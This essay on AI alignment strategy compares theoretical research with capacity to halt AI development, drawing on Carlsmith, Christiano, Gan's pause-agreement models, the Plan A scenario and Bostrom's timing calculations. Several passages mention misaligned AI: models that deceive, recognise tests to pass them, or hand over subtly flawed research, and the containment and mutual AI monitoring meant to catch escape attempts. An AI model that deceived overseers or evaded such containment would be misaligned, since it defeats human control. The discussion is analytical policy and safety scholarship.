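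*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's approach to modeling agents that cannot include the true environment among their initial hypotheses. Roughly, such an agent can hold a hypothesis that describes only part of the world and plan for the worst case in the rest. The goal is a general theory of when these agents learn to do well, which would guarantee that an agent's losses stay within a known limit even though its picture of the world is incomplete.

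In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy extended the most general existing theory of regret to this setting in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, published in PMLR, a series of machine-learning proceedings. They say in their announcement, *New Paper*, that their bounds are not quite as tight as those of the original theory. Their algorithm forms beliefs in a way that resembles Garrabrant induction, MIRI's method for judging unproved mathematical statements. MIRI's leaders had given up on that line of work by then, but it was still useful to somebody else, as one would expect if the research-first argument is right. Another paper by Kosoy was on the *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, so specialists outside AI safety take the mathematics seriously.

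A regret bound is a guarantee about how well an agent pursues a goal, and an agent with a harmful goal and low regret would be very dangerous. The programme therefore needs a theory of how an agent could learn what people want. It must also be connected to real systems, because developers do not build today's models from a theory of agents. If theorists cannot make that connection, the guarantees will not apply to any existing system.

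### Public money for many approaches

*The Alignment Project*, from the government-run UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a fund launched in 2025 that has spread over £27 million across more than 60 projects, with grants of up to £1 million. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, charities, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

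UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Achieving the first would let people use a system whose goals they do not trust, while achieving the second would make it reasonable to trust a system's goals. The projects use very different tools, including learning theory and economics, so no single proof would show that the fund had succeeded. The fund awarded its first grants in February 2026, too recently for much to have come of them.

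The fund's figures support the claim that research lacks money more than willing people. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, though that count doesn't show how many were good. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. A few wealthy donors could match these sums, but they could not buy an international treaty. Research funding also depends on governments' priorities, however. The UK government had promised a second round, but UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

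### The developers' version

Amodei also puts research ahead of stopping, but for him research is the main plan. He expects it to work, largely through experiments on real systems. In his November 2026 essay he wrote that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks "very small". He proposes legislation to slow development but does not want to stop it. He opposes stopping because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first, believes AI can be built safely, and thinks stopping would give up great benefits.

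Of Amodei's reasons, only the belief that AI can be built safely concerns how hard alignment is, and in a hard world that belief is false. The benefits of AI then carry much less weight, because nobody could safely get them from systems nobody can control. The worry about authoritarian states remains, but only as an objection to a halt that leaves them out. Amodei has promised to stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely, but that promise covers only Anthropic. His position is coherent for somebody confident of an easy or intermediate world, but as insurance against a hard one, it depends on a wider halt that he calls infeasible.

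In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by having them try to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The agents' best method against deception worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat the ideas of experienced human researchers. This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that researchers know how to measure. If alignment is hard, there will probably also be failures that they cannot measure, such as a model that passes every test because it recognises the tests.

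Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the opposing view from the AI Futures Project. He does not think developers are "just a year or two away" from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States does not have that long a lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as he could without losing to China.

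### If the theory is late

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. By Carlsmith's rough yardstick, that reduction is worth four years of all non-AI existential risk, which is a great deal for one small organisation. But Christiano directs ARC, and he made the estimate in an essay that invites people to apply for jobs there. Even if he is right, ARC's full solution will probably not arrive in time. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, said when the Alignment Project opened that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development.

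One reply is that researchers need not spend long on a theoretical approach that fails. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, after which the researchers could move on. This holds for ARC because it has a definite standard, whether its estimates beat sampling. Failure is much harder to identify in a programme such as infra-Bayesianism.

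A better reply is that unfinished theory can make later help from AI more useful. Christiano expects AI systems to struggle most with projects that people have not already systematised. Theorists who turn a vague worry about deception into a precise mathematical problem give those systems something they can work on, with answers that people can check. ARC is already hiring somebody to automate its research. On this view, theorists do not have to finish before dangerous systems arrive, but they have to get far enough for AI to take over the work. The work would still take some time after that, and research cannot supply that time.

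### If developers do not adopt it

An alignment solution protects nobody if the developers who most need it ignore it. Theorists can make adoption more likely by keeping it cheap. ARC is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training, and it calls a doubling of training costs "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". That is true for humanity as a whole, but for a company that believes its rival will not pay, doubling the cost of its largest training runs could mean losing the race. A method this expensive would probably have to be required by law.

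Amodei relies on what he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that other companies can adopt them, and uses competition to encourage them to do so. He asks people who join the company because of some responsible practice to tell the employers they turned down, and says that those employers almost always become more interested in it. This may well work for practices that attract staff and customers at a modest cost. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In thezvi's view, Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race on safety, which is a poor exchange if the safety standards at the top are still inadequate.

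Some developers won't adopt the method even if it costs little and others set a good example, so governments would have to require it everywhere. That should be easier to agree on than a halt, because companies that comply can keep building and selling AI. Governments would still need inspectors who can tell whether a developer is using the method, and some way to stop one that refuses.

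## The case that research and halting capacity need each other

A plan that prioritizes research still needs some way to stop a developer who refuses to use the results. If the priority is instead to halt development, researchers are still needed to find a safe way to resume it. Many people who worry about hard alignment therefore want both, and Carlsmith has explained the reasons in the most detail.

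### Three security factors

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) names three "security factors" that largely determine how well humanity handles the alignment problem. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Alignment research mostly serves safety progress, though it also helps people evaluate risk. Halting capacity is a strong form of capability restraint.

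He compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, but only a weak flashlight for finding it. The lamp stands for safety progress and the flashlight for risk evaluation. Restraint is the explorers' ability to stay where they are until they have melted the slime ahead. The lamp is little use if the explorers won't stop to melt the slime, and they still need it to clear the path once they stop.

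Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which runs up to the most powerful system it could build safely. Research extends the safety range, and restraint keeps the frontier within it. To reach superintelligence safely, a developer has to extend its range that far and never exceed it on the way. Because each developer has its own frontier and range, one careless developer can undo the caution of all the others.

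Carlsmith wants humanity to be able to survive somewhat harder versions of the alignment problem than it could now, but he does not want people to prepare for every conceivable version. He gives the example of a breakthrough that lets anybody turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence. Only a highly coercive and centralised world government could guard against that, and it would do great harm if the breakthrough never came.

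### When each hedge raises the value of the other

Carlsmith's basic argument for restraint is that safety progress takes time. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter.

Let *a* be the yearly rate at which research succeeds, and let *T* be the number of years before somebody builds systems that nobody can control without a solution. If the chance of success is the same every year, the chance that researchers succeed in time is

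1 − exp(−*aT*).

Suppose the world has three years left, and a ten-year halt would extend that to thirteen. In the hard case *a* is 0.02, which gives roughly a 2% chance of success in any year. In the easy case *a* is 0.5, which gives about 39%.

| | Three years | Thirteen years | Gain from the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard case** (*a* = 0.02) | 5.8% | 22.9% | 17 points |
| **Hard case, research doubled** (*a* = 0.04) | 11.3% | 40.5% | 29 points |
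| **Easy case** (*a* = 0.5) | 77.7% | 99.8% | 22 points |
| **Easy case, research doubled** (*a* = 1) | 95.0% | Nearly 100% | 5 points |

In the hard case, doubling the research and having a halt each make the other more valuable. Doubling the research adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success without a halt and about 18 with one. In the easy case, each makes the other less valuable, because either alone would probably be enough. A small increase in one hedge raises the value of the other until *aT* reaches 1, where the chance of success is 63%, and lowers it beyond that point.

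A halt also helps in the easy case, where most of its benefit comes early. A two-year halt would add 14 points in that case and less than 4 in the hard case. Anyone who wants a halt as insurance against hard alignment therefore needs a fairly long one, or a way to speed up research during it.

Research and halting capacity strengthen each other in this calculation because the halt is temporary. If governments could maintain a halt indefinitely, it would prevent the catastrophe by itself, and research would matter less as a halt became more likely.

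The calculation's other assumptions are generous. They are that the halt happens and lasts exactly ten years, that research continues at its old rate during the halt, that doubling the effort doubles the rate of success, that people recognise a solution when they have one, and that every developer adopts it.

MIRI rejects several of these. It thinks extra money and people would barely raise *a*, that almost nobody could tell a working solution from a fatal one, and that researchers might need generations. If *a* were 0.001, a ten-year halt would raise the chance of success from 0.3% to 1.3%, and a hundred-year halt would raise it to only about 10%. The hedges would still help each other, but so little that only a very long halt or a way to raise *a* enormously would be worth having. This fits the hope of MIRI's leaders that people will enhance human intelligence first.

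Carlsmith would object to the constant rate for a different reason. He expects the first years of a halt to be the most productive, since researchers could begin with the easiest problems. He also hopes that AI systems will do much of the work, because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". If AI help raised *a* from 0.02 to 0.2 for the ten years of the halt, the chance of success in the hard case would be 87% instead of 22.9%. The result therefore depends more on whether AI could do such research safely and well than on whether the halt lasts ten years or twelve.

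### How much time restraint could buy

Carlsmith thinks a halt is more likely to last a few years than a few decades, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance level halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

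Progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but AI researchers could speed it up again. Carlsmith still thinks that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a potentially world-ending system for at least a few years. If he is right, researchers cannot wait until a halt to start the hard work. Christiano gives the same reason for starting on theory now.

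Countries would have to agree to hold back together. Carlsmith thinks competition may be less of an obstacle to this than many people believe. They think agreement is impossible because they picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh the benefits of winning. Two such countries could both end up racing or both end up waiting, depending partly on what each expects the other to do.

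A government that does not believe in the danger would race anyway. Carlsmith says that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, has stressed this problem. Research might also persuade a sceptical government if it convincingly showed that aligned behaviour in tests does not carry over to dangerous situations. Carlsmith counts making the case for restraint among the uses of technical work.

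### What restraint could cost

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI development but thinks they could do more harm than good. His main worry is that they could concentrate power. He is not very worried about this within a single country, because a regulator can approve a product without making it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Rival countries have no such neutral authority over them. Governments might merge all frontier development into a single project, or one country might use military supremacy to impose its rules on the rest.

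Enforcement would make this worse. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but governments would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself" to be sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. A halt that controls only compute avoids much of this danger and probably ends sooner.

He also concedes that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. A country might restrain its own companies while a rival does not, or a joint pause might give the rival time to catch up. A country might also have to show its most valuable methods to an international body that judges whether new systems are safe, and the inspectors could pass those methods to a rival. He thinks people who worry about alignment have often been unwilling to admit this trade-off.

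A badly designed halt could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. It could also build up an "overhang", a stock of unused chips and ideas that developers would turn into very rapid progress once the halt ended. The harm from delay also grows with each extra year of a halt. Carlsmith therefore opposes requiring something like a formal proof of safety before development can resume, and accepts that a halt could stop being worthwhile even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

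These dangers are reasons to keep a halt short, and so to have research well advanced before it starts. Carlsmith disagrees with people who would give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. He says their position would make more sense for someone highly confident that humanity can survive only through an international ban lasting several decades, and he does not think anyone should be that confident.

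### Building the tools before deciding to use them

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then improve faster than people learn to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

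The statement's 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, commented that people must build the tools "before we need them". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort has to be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

People can sign such a statement while disagreeing about how hard alignment is and what they would do with the tools. Four months later, Amodei called pausing infeasible. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would support using it to halt development.

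The best reason to build the tools early is that they take time to build. If people learn that alignment is hard only one year before a dangerous system arrives, a monitoring system that takes two years to install won't be ready in time. In the invented calculation above, *T* would stay at three years even if everybody wanted a halt. So waiting for proof of danger is a poor plan for halting capacity, just as it is for theory.

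### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published the same month, combines both hedges in one timetable. It is a detailed scenario of what its writers think governments should do, which they call Plan A and describe as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

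The two countries make their deal in 2029. Companies keep training and selling AI under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate, and each side checks the other's data centres. The countries pause in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment over the following years. They resume in 2040 if the work has succeeded.

The plan's dates come from weighing the dangers of going too fast against those of going too slowly. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains the dangers of delay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The deal might collapse, as some arms control agreements have. The American-Russian START treaties held for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One side might also hide some chips. The project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing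 chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let small laboratories train dangerous systems. By this reasoning, a halt can last only so long, and researchers have to finish before it ends.

Plan A delays the pause until AI reaches top-human level because such systems could do an enormous amount of research while, it argues, still being weak enough to contain. Guards would search people for storage devices, and connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a system out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers would first use the systems to build more trustworthy ones, and then give those the main alignment problem. Plan A therefore tries to raise both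 *a* and *T* in the calculation above.

Containment protects people from a system that tries to escape, but it does not make the system's research reliable. A system with the wrong goals could hand over plausible work with a hidden flaw, and an honest one might produce the conceptual "slop" that Christiano worries about. The project is meant to address this by making the systems trustworthy in stages, which works only if people can check each stage. If MIRI is right that any system able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use, Plan A would raise capabilities for several years to get research that it could not safely obtain.

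Plan A also makes optimistic assumptions about politics by design. Alexander explains that in the scenario the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as one would expect. The scenario is therefore useful for seeing how the two hedges could fit together, but it provides little evidence of how likely governments are to try. The project expects the slowdown to cost much less than one might think. Rodriguez and Cox write in their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, that the economy in the scenario would still roughly double every year.

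### How long a pause could hold

Plan A depends on a pause lasting five years. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rival countries would have reason to keep to an agreement to pause. One country leads the other by six months. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, and each worries that the other will cheat.

At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up. But chips keep accumulating even if nobody uses them to train stronger models, so a country that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. After 24 months of pause, it would need only 5.74 months. The other country then has less time to detect the cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more intensive and expensive inspections. Each government will pay for inspections only up to the value of what it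 gains by cooperating. With Gan's numbers, the cost of the inspections needed reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

Gan then adds a commitment to safety research, with inspectors verifying that the follower does as much of it as the leader. The follower can still catch up as quickly, but cooperation is now safer and so worth more to both countries. Both are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections. The agreement now holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections would have a larger effect, keeping the agreement in place until month 31.8.

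Gan argues that research helps keep a halt in place, because governments have more reason to stay in a pause that is making them safer. This reverses the usual argument, in which a halt gives researchers time. The extra six or seven months would be valuable if the first years of research are the most productive.

The exact dates mean very little, because Gan chose the national payoffs and inspection costs rather than estimating them. The model's 32% cut in risk from matched safety research comes from a simulated 36-month pause, in which the chance of catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies that cut to the 10% risk he assumed for the bargaining between governments. The countries never agree to a pause if inspections cost twice as much, or if the follower has as much compute as the leader and inspections don't become cheaper. Even when a pause is worthwhile for both countries, they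 may still race, because racing remains a stable outcome.

The results also change when Gan uses the higher risks from the underlying scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4, a much shorter time than Plan A needs. If the risk of unpaced development is 25% and inspections cost the usual amount, the agreement fails almost at once. The model gives some support to the idea that shared safety research makes a pause sturdier, but none to the idea that it would sustain a pause for five years.

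### Taking compute for safety from customers

Gan's agreement model builds on a model, also used in his companion papers, of a single developer progressing from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed. The developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Gan set the model to match the AI Futures Project's judgments that the chance of catastrophe is 75% with no slowdown and 40% with a year's pause at the beginning.

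If the developer quadruples safety research to 20% of its compute and takes all of the increase from customers, capability research continues at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is about 51% under Gan's equations. The table combines this change with the pause. The two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from his equations, not quoted from *Agreements Have a Clock*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Safety research at 5% of compute | Safety research at 20% of compute |
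|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | 75% | 51% |
| **One-year pause at the start** | 40% | 15% |

The pause lowers the risk by about 35 percentage points in either column, so in this scenario neither hedge makes the other much more or less valuable. This is roughly what one would expect of a problem between the hard and easy cases in the earlier calculation. A developer that cannot get its rivals to pause can still greatly reduce the risk by doing more safety research, but the remaining 51% is far too high to accept.

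A rival that keeps racing makes slowing down less effective and gives the leading country another reason to invest in safety. Gan estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race at full speed. If the leader slows capability research to the best constant rate that still keeps it ahead, and leaves safety research at 5% of compute, the chance falls to 57%. If it instead gives 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety, the chance is 41%. Gan attributes the difference to the safety research.

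These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends for everybody when the first country completes its AI programme. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. That chance rises to 79% if the follower's programme also has to run to completion.

For anyone preparing for hard alignment, the largest assumption in Gan's model is that safety research reliably works. Each month of research adds a fixed amount of knowledge, and the model is set so that a year of pausing brings the risk down to 40%. If alignment is hard, a month of research might add almost nothing. Extra compute for safety would then achieve little, and so would a pause, because in the model a pause reduces danger only by letting safety knowledge build up before development resumes. A pause in which researchers learned nothing would slightly raise the total risk,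 since the systems already in use would stay dangerous for longer.

Going from 5% to 20% also means giving up a third of the compute that serves customers, which few companies would do while rivals go on selling. To require the increase of every developer, a government would need to see what developers use their chips for, and that ability is much of what it would need to enforce a pause.

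## The case that halting machinery costs too much if alignment is easy

A government that can see what every large data centre is doing has considerable power, even if it never orders anyone to stop. People who expect alignment to be manageable think it unwise to create that power for an emergency that will probably never come. They point out that engineers can read and adjust every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and that training already makes models follow instructions fairly well. If capability grows gradually, developers can also use each well-tested generation of systems to help check the next. If the optimists are right, the world would take on the burdens of halting machinery for almost no benefit.

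Halting machinery imposes costs for as long as it exists. Mistakenly using it to stop safe development would probably cost far more, but might never happen. Critics often treat the two as one cost, though someone could easily think one is large and the other small.

### What it costs to have the machinery

The expense is the smallest objection to halting machinery. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear safeguards, about a millionth of the world's economic output. An AI regime would probably need more, because chips are easier to move than reactors and inspectors would have to work out what a data centre is computing. But even a regime a hundred times as expensive would take less than 0.02% of world output. The estimate for AI is rough, since nobody has run such a regime. Li Gan's model of a two-country pause depends heavily on the price of inspections,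 which he had to assume.

Developers would also have to file reports, let outsiders into their buildings, and accept some risk that their best methods reach a competitor. Their customers would lose some privacy. An inspector who learns only how much computing a site has done poses little threat to anyone's secrets, but may be unable to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary service to customers. To tell them apart more reliably, inspectors would need developers and customers to reveal more.

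Critics worry most about the power that halting machinery would give to whoever controls it. The AI researcher Nora Belrose feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably need "a worldwide police state" to avoid failing in the long run. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes both and disagrees. It considers a boring future more likely, in which regulation stifles AI while the rest of society carries on as before.

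Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without a world government, which is evidence for the boring future. But few countries could ever make nuclear weapons, whereas the number of firms and countries able to make or rent powerful AI is rising fast. The danger therefore depends on how long the machinery has to work. Governments could enforce a halt of a few years by watching only the largest data centres, but a halt of several decades would eventually require them to control hardware that small companies own, and Belrose's fear would be much harder to dismiss.

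### What it costs to use the machinery by mistake

If a government halts frontier development when the next systems would have been safe, the most direct loss is the good those systems would have done. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. A halt could also cause a recession. Bostrom worries that lower hopes for the future would lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources.

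A halt that covers only some countries also changes who develops AI. The developers least concerned about safety have the most reason to move abroad or carry on in secret. If the rules exempt national security, research may shift into military programmes, where Bostrom expects less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. This could create danger even if alignment is easy, because careless developers may not use the methods that work.

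A temporary pause could also continue after the reason for it is gone. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which began as a short suspension for some plants. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Bostrom suggests that an AI pause could be prolonged in the way a swimmer who means to go in balks at the cold water every time. The officials who decide when to resume might do the same at each deadline, especially if they are always young and healthy enough to wait. Competition between developers would normally end the delays, so the danger is greatest when a single international body controls the timing.

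A mistaken halt may be hard to recognise because it stops people from building the systems whose safety would have shown that the halt was unnecessary.

Even calling for a halt carries risks. If people warn of disaster and none comes, the public may ignore the next warning, and a pause that comes too early could use up the willingness to pause later. *AI pause the case for ASAP* describes the second worry as a belief in limited "pausing credit" and finds it very questionable. The belief depends on a guess about public opinion, and governments might just as well learn from a modest early pause how to run a longer one.

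A participant in the exchange published as *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argues that pausing would be worse than going fast, partly because a pause would be unlikely to last and would introduce "very destructive incentives" in the meantime. The critic does not claim that going fast is safe.

### How long should the living wait?

In his paper, Bostrom weighs the benefits and downsides of delay in unusual detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with an otherwise fatal disease, which stands for ageing and every other cause of death. He considers only the interests of people alive now (a person-affecting view) and sets aside stranger questions, such as whether digital minds matter morally.

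He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would reduce everybody's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching gives people more expected life when

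(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, so the 97% limit depends on very long lives.

Next he lets people wait while researchers make the launch safer. Before the launch, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch at a rate *m*₁ of 1/1,400. The chance of catastrophe falls at a continuous rate *r* for as long as they wait. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until that chance has fallen to

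(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Roughly, people should keep waiting as long as another year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year. The table gives some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports, with a column for each chance of catastrophe if somebody launched superintelligence today.

| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
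|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If alignment is easy, a long halt makes no sense on these figures because the risk is low from the start. In the top row, where alignment is so hard that research achieves nothing, launching at once is still better, even with an 80% chance that everybody dies. Waiting would save nobody, because the people alive today would die of old age before the risk came down. This result is more surprising, since ordinary reasoning about insurance treats a hard world as the one where a halt is most valuable.

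When research is slow, the best wait before launch depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If research cuts risk by 1% a year from a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero. It rises to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, then falls back to zero if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now. When research halves the risk every year, the best wait at the same starting risk stays between about three and four years whatever the assumptions. Anyone who expects alignment to be hard is therefore relying on the part of the model where reasonable people's preferences about time can shift the answer by decades.

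Bostrom also models a person who values extra years less as life gets longer and so is less willing to gamble. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, this person waits 4.4 years and then launches with a 48% chance of killing everyone.

### A short pause at the end

In Bostrom's more realistic version, the pace of safety research changes over time. He expects it to be fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes available, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help. He defines AGI loosely and treats it as closely related to superintelligence. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on.

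If the risk in this scenario starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years after AGI arrives, long enough to cut the remaining risk nearly in half. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and five years if it starts at 95%. Bostrom's advice to somebody who could also control how soon AGI arrives is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 50%, that person should skip the five-year wait for AGI and go straight to the pause.

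Bostrom prefers a kind of pause that needs no government, which Carlsmith also describes, in which a leading developer uses its lead to work on safety until a competitor catches up. But Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only "a small number of months". A developer with a three-month lead cannot pause for 1.3 years this way. By Bostrom's own figures, then, some capacity to pause rivals together is needed. He mentions that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest sites are idle. His calculation is a better argument against long or early halts than against preparing for a short one, and he says that it does not support any particular policy by itself.

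### What the calculation leaves out

Many of the replies are about future people. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, found the paper shocking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make future generations central to the study of extinction. Two decades earlier, Bostrom had argued that a delay of over 10 million years could be justified if it lowered existential risk by a single percentage point. Counting future people thus lengthens the best delay from months to millions of years, a far larger effect than that of any change in his tables.

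In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several people objected that those alive today care deeply about whether humanity continues. One compared the paper's view to that of someone willing to kill to extend their own life. Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and so is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments act more as if only existing citizens mattered than as if future people counted equally. His reply justifies the calculation, but anyone using the results to set policy would still have to decide how much weight to give the future people it leaves out.

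Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anybody takes such a risk, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom acknowledges that old and ill people would gain most from an early launch. Young and healthy people have more time to wait for better odds, and using one average life expectancy for the whole population hides this conflict.

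Another commenter asked why the paper does not treat medical research as a rival route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best pause. In one of the paper's examples, AGI is available immediately, the risk is 50%, and medicine has already reduced death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. The best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years for people who care more about the distant future. Funding ordinary research on ageing therefore reduces the number of lives lost to a halt. A further objection was that some failed attempts at alignment might leave survivors in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Counting such outcomes would lower the risk worth accepting, though nobody in the discussion said by how much.

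Bostrom's constant death rate also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. He chose 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. But the actual rate is 0.75% a year, the figure Carlsmith uses, because most people are still far from old age. If Bostrom's formula uses that rate and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a first short wait becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 6% rather than about 19%. The correction matters less for delays of several decades, because today's young people would be old by then, but it makes a substantial difference for pauses of the length he recommends.

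### When the machinery is worth building

A break-even calculation can combine the standing cost with the cost of a mistaken halt. Let a good future be worth 1, and let all the numbers be invented. A halt works in 30% of hard worlds, and when it works it is worth 0.25, or a quarter of a good future. The machinery costs 0.001 to build and maintain, whether or not anybody uses it. A mistaken halt costs 0.05. If *p* is the probability of a hard world and *f* is the share of easy worlds in which somebody halts by mistake, building pays when

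0.3 × 0.25 × *p* > 0.001 + 0.05 × *f* × (1 − *p*).

If mistaken halts occur in 10% of easy worlds, building the halting machinery is worthwhile once the probability of a hard world exceeds 7.5%. That threshold rises to 26% if they occur in half of easy worlds and falls to 1.3% if they never occur. The standing cost has little effect here because its assumed value, 0.001, is small beside the other numbers, but people who fear tyranny will not accept that value. The table shows how far the threshold moves when one input changes.

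| Probability of a hard world above which building pays | Mistaken halts in 10% of easy worlds | Mistaken halts in 50% of easy worlds |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting numbers** | 7.5% | 26% |
| **Halt works in 10% of hard worlds, not 30%** | 20% | 52% |
| **Mistaken halt costs 0.2, not 0.05** | 22% | 58% |
| **Machinery adds a 1% risk of permanent tyranny, which destroys all value** | 20% | 36% |
| **All three changes** | 69% | 89% |

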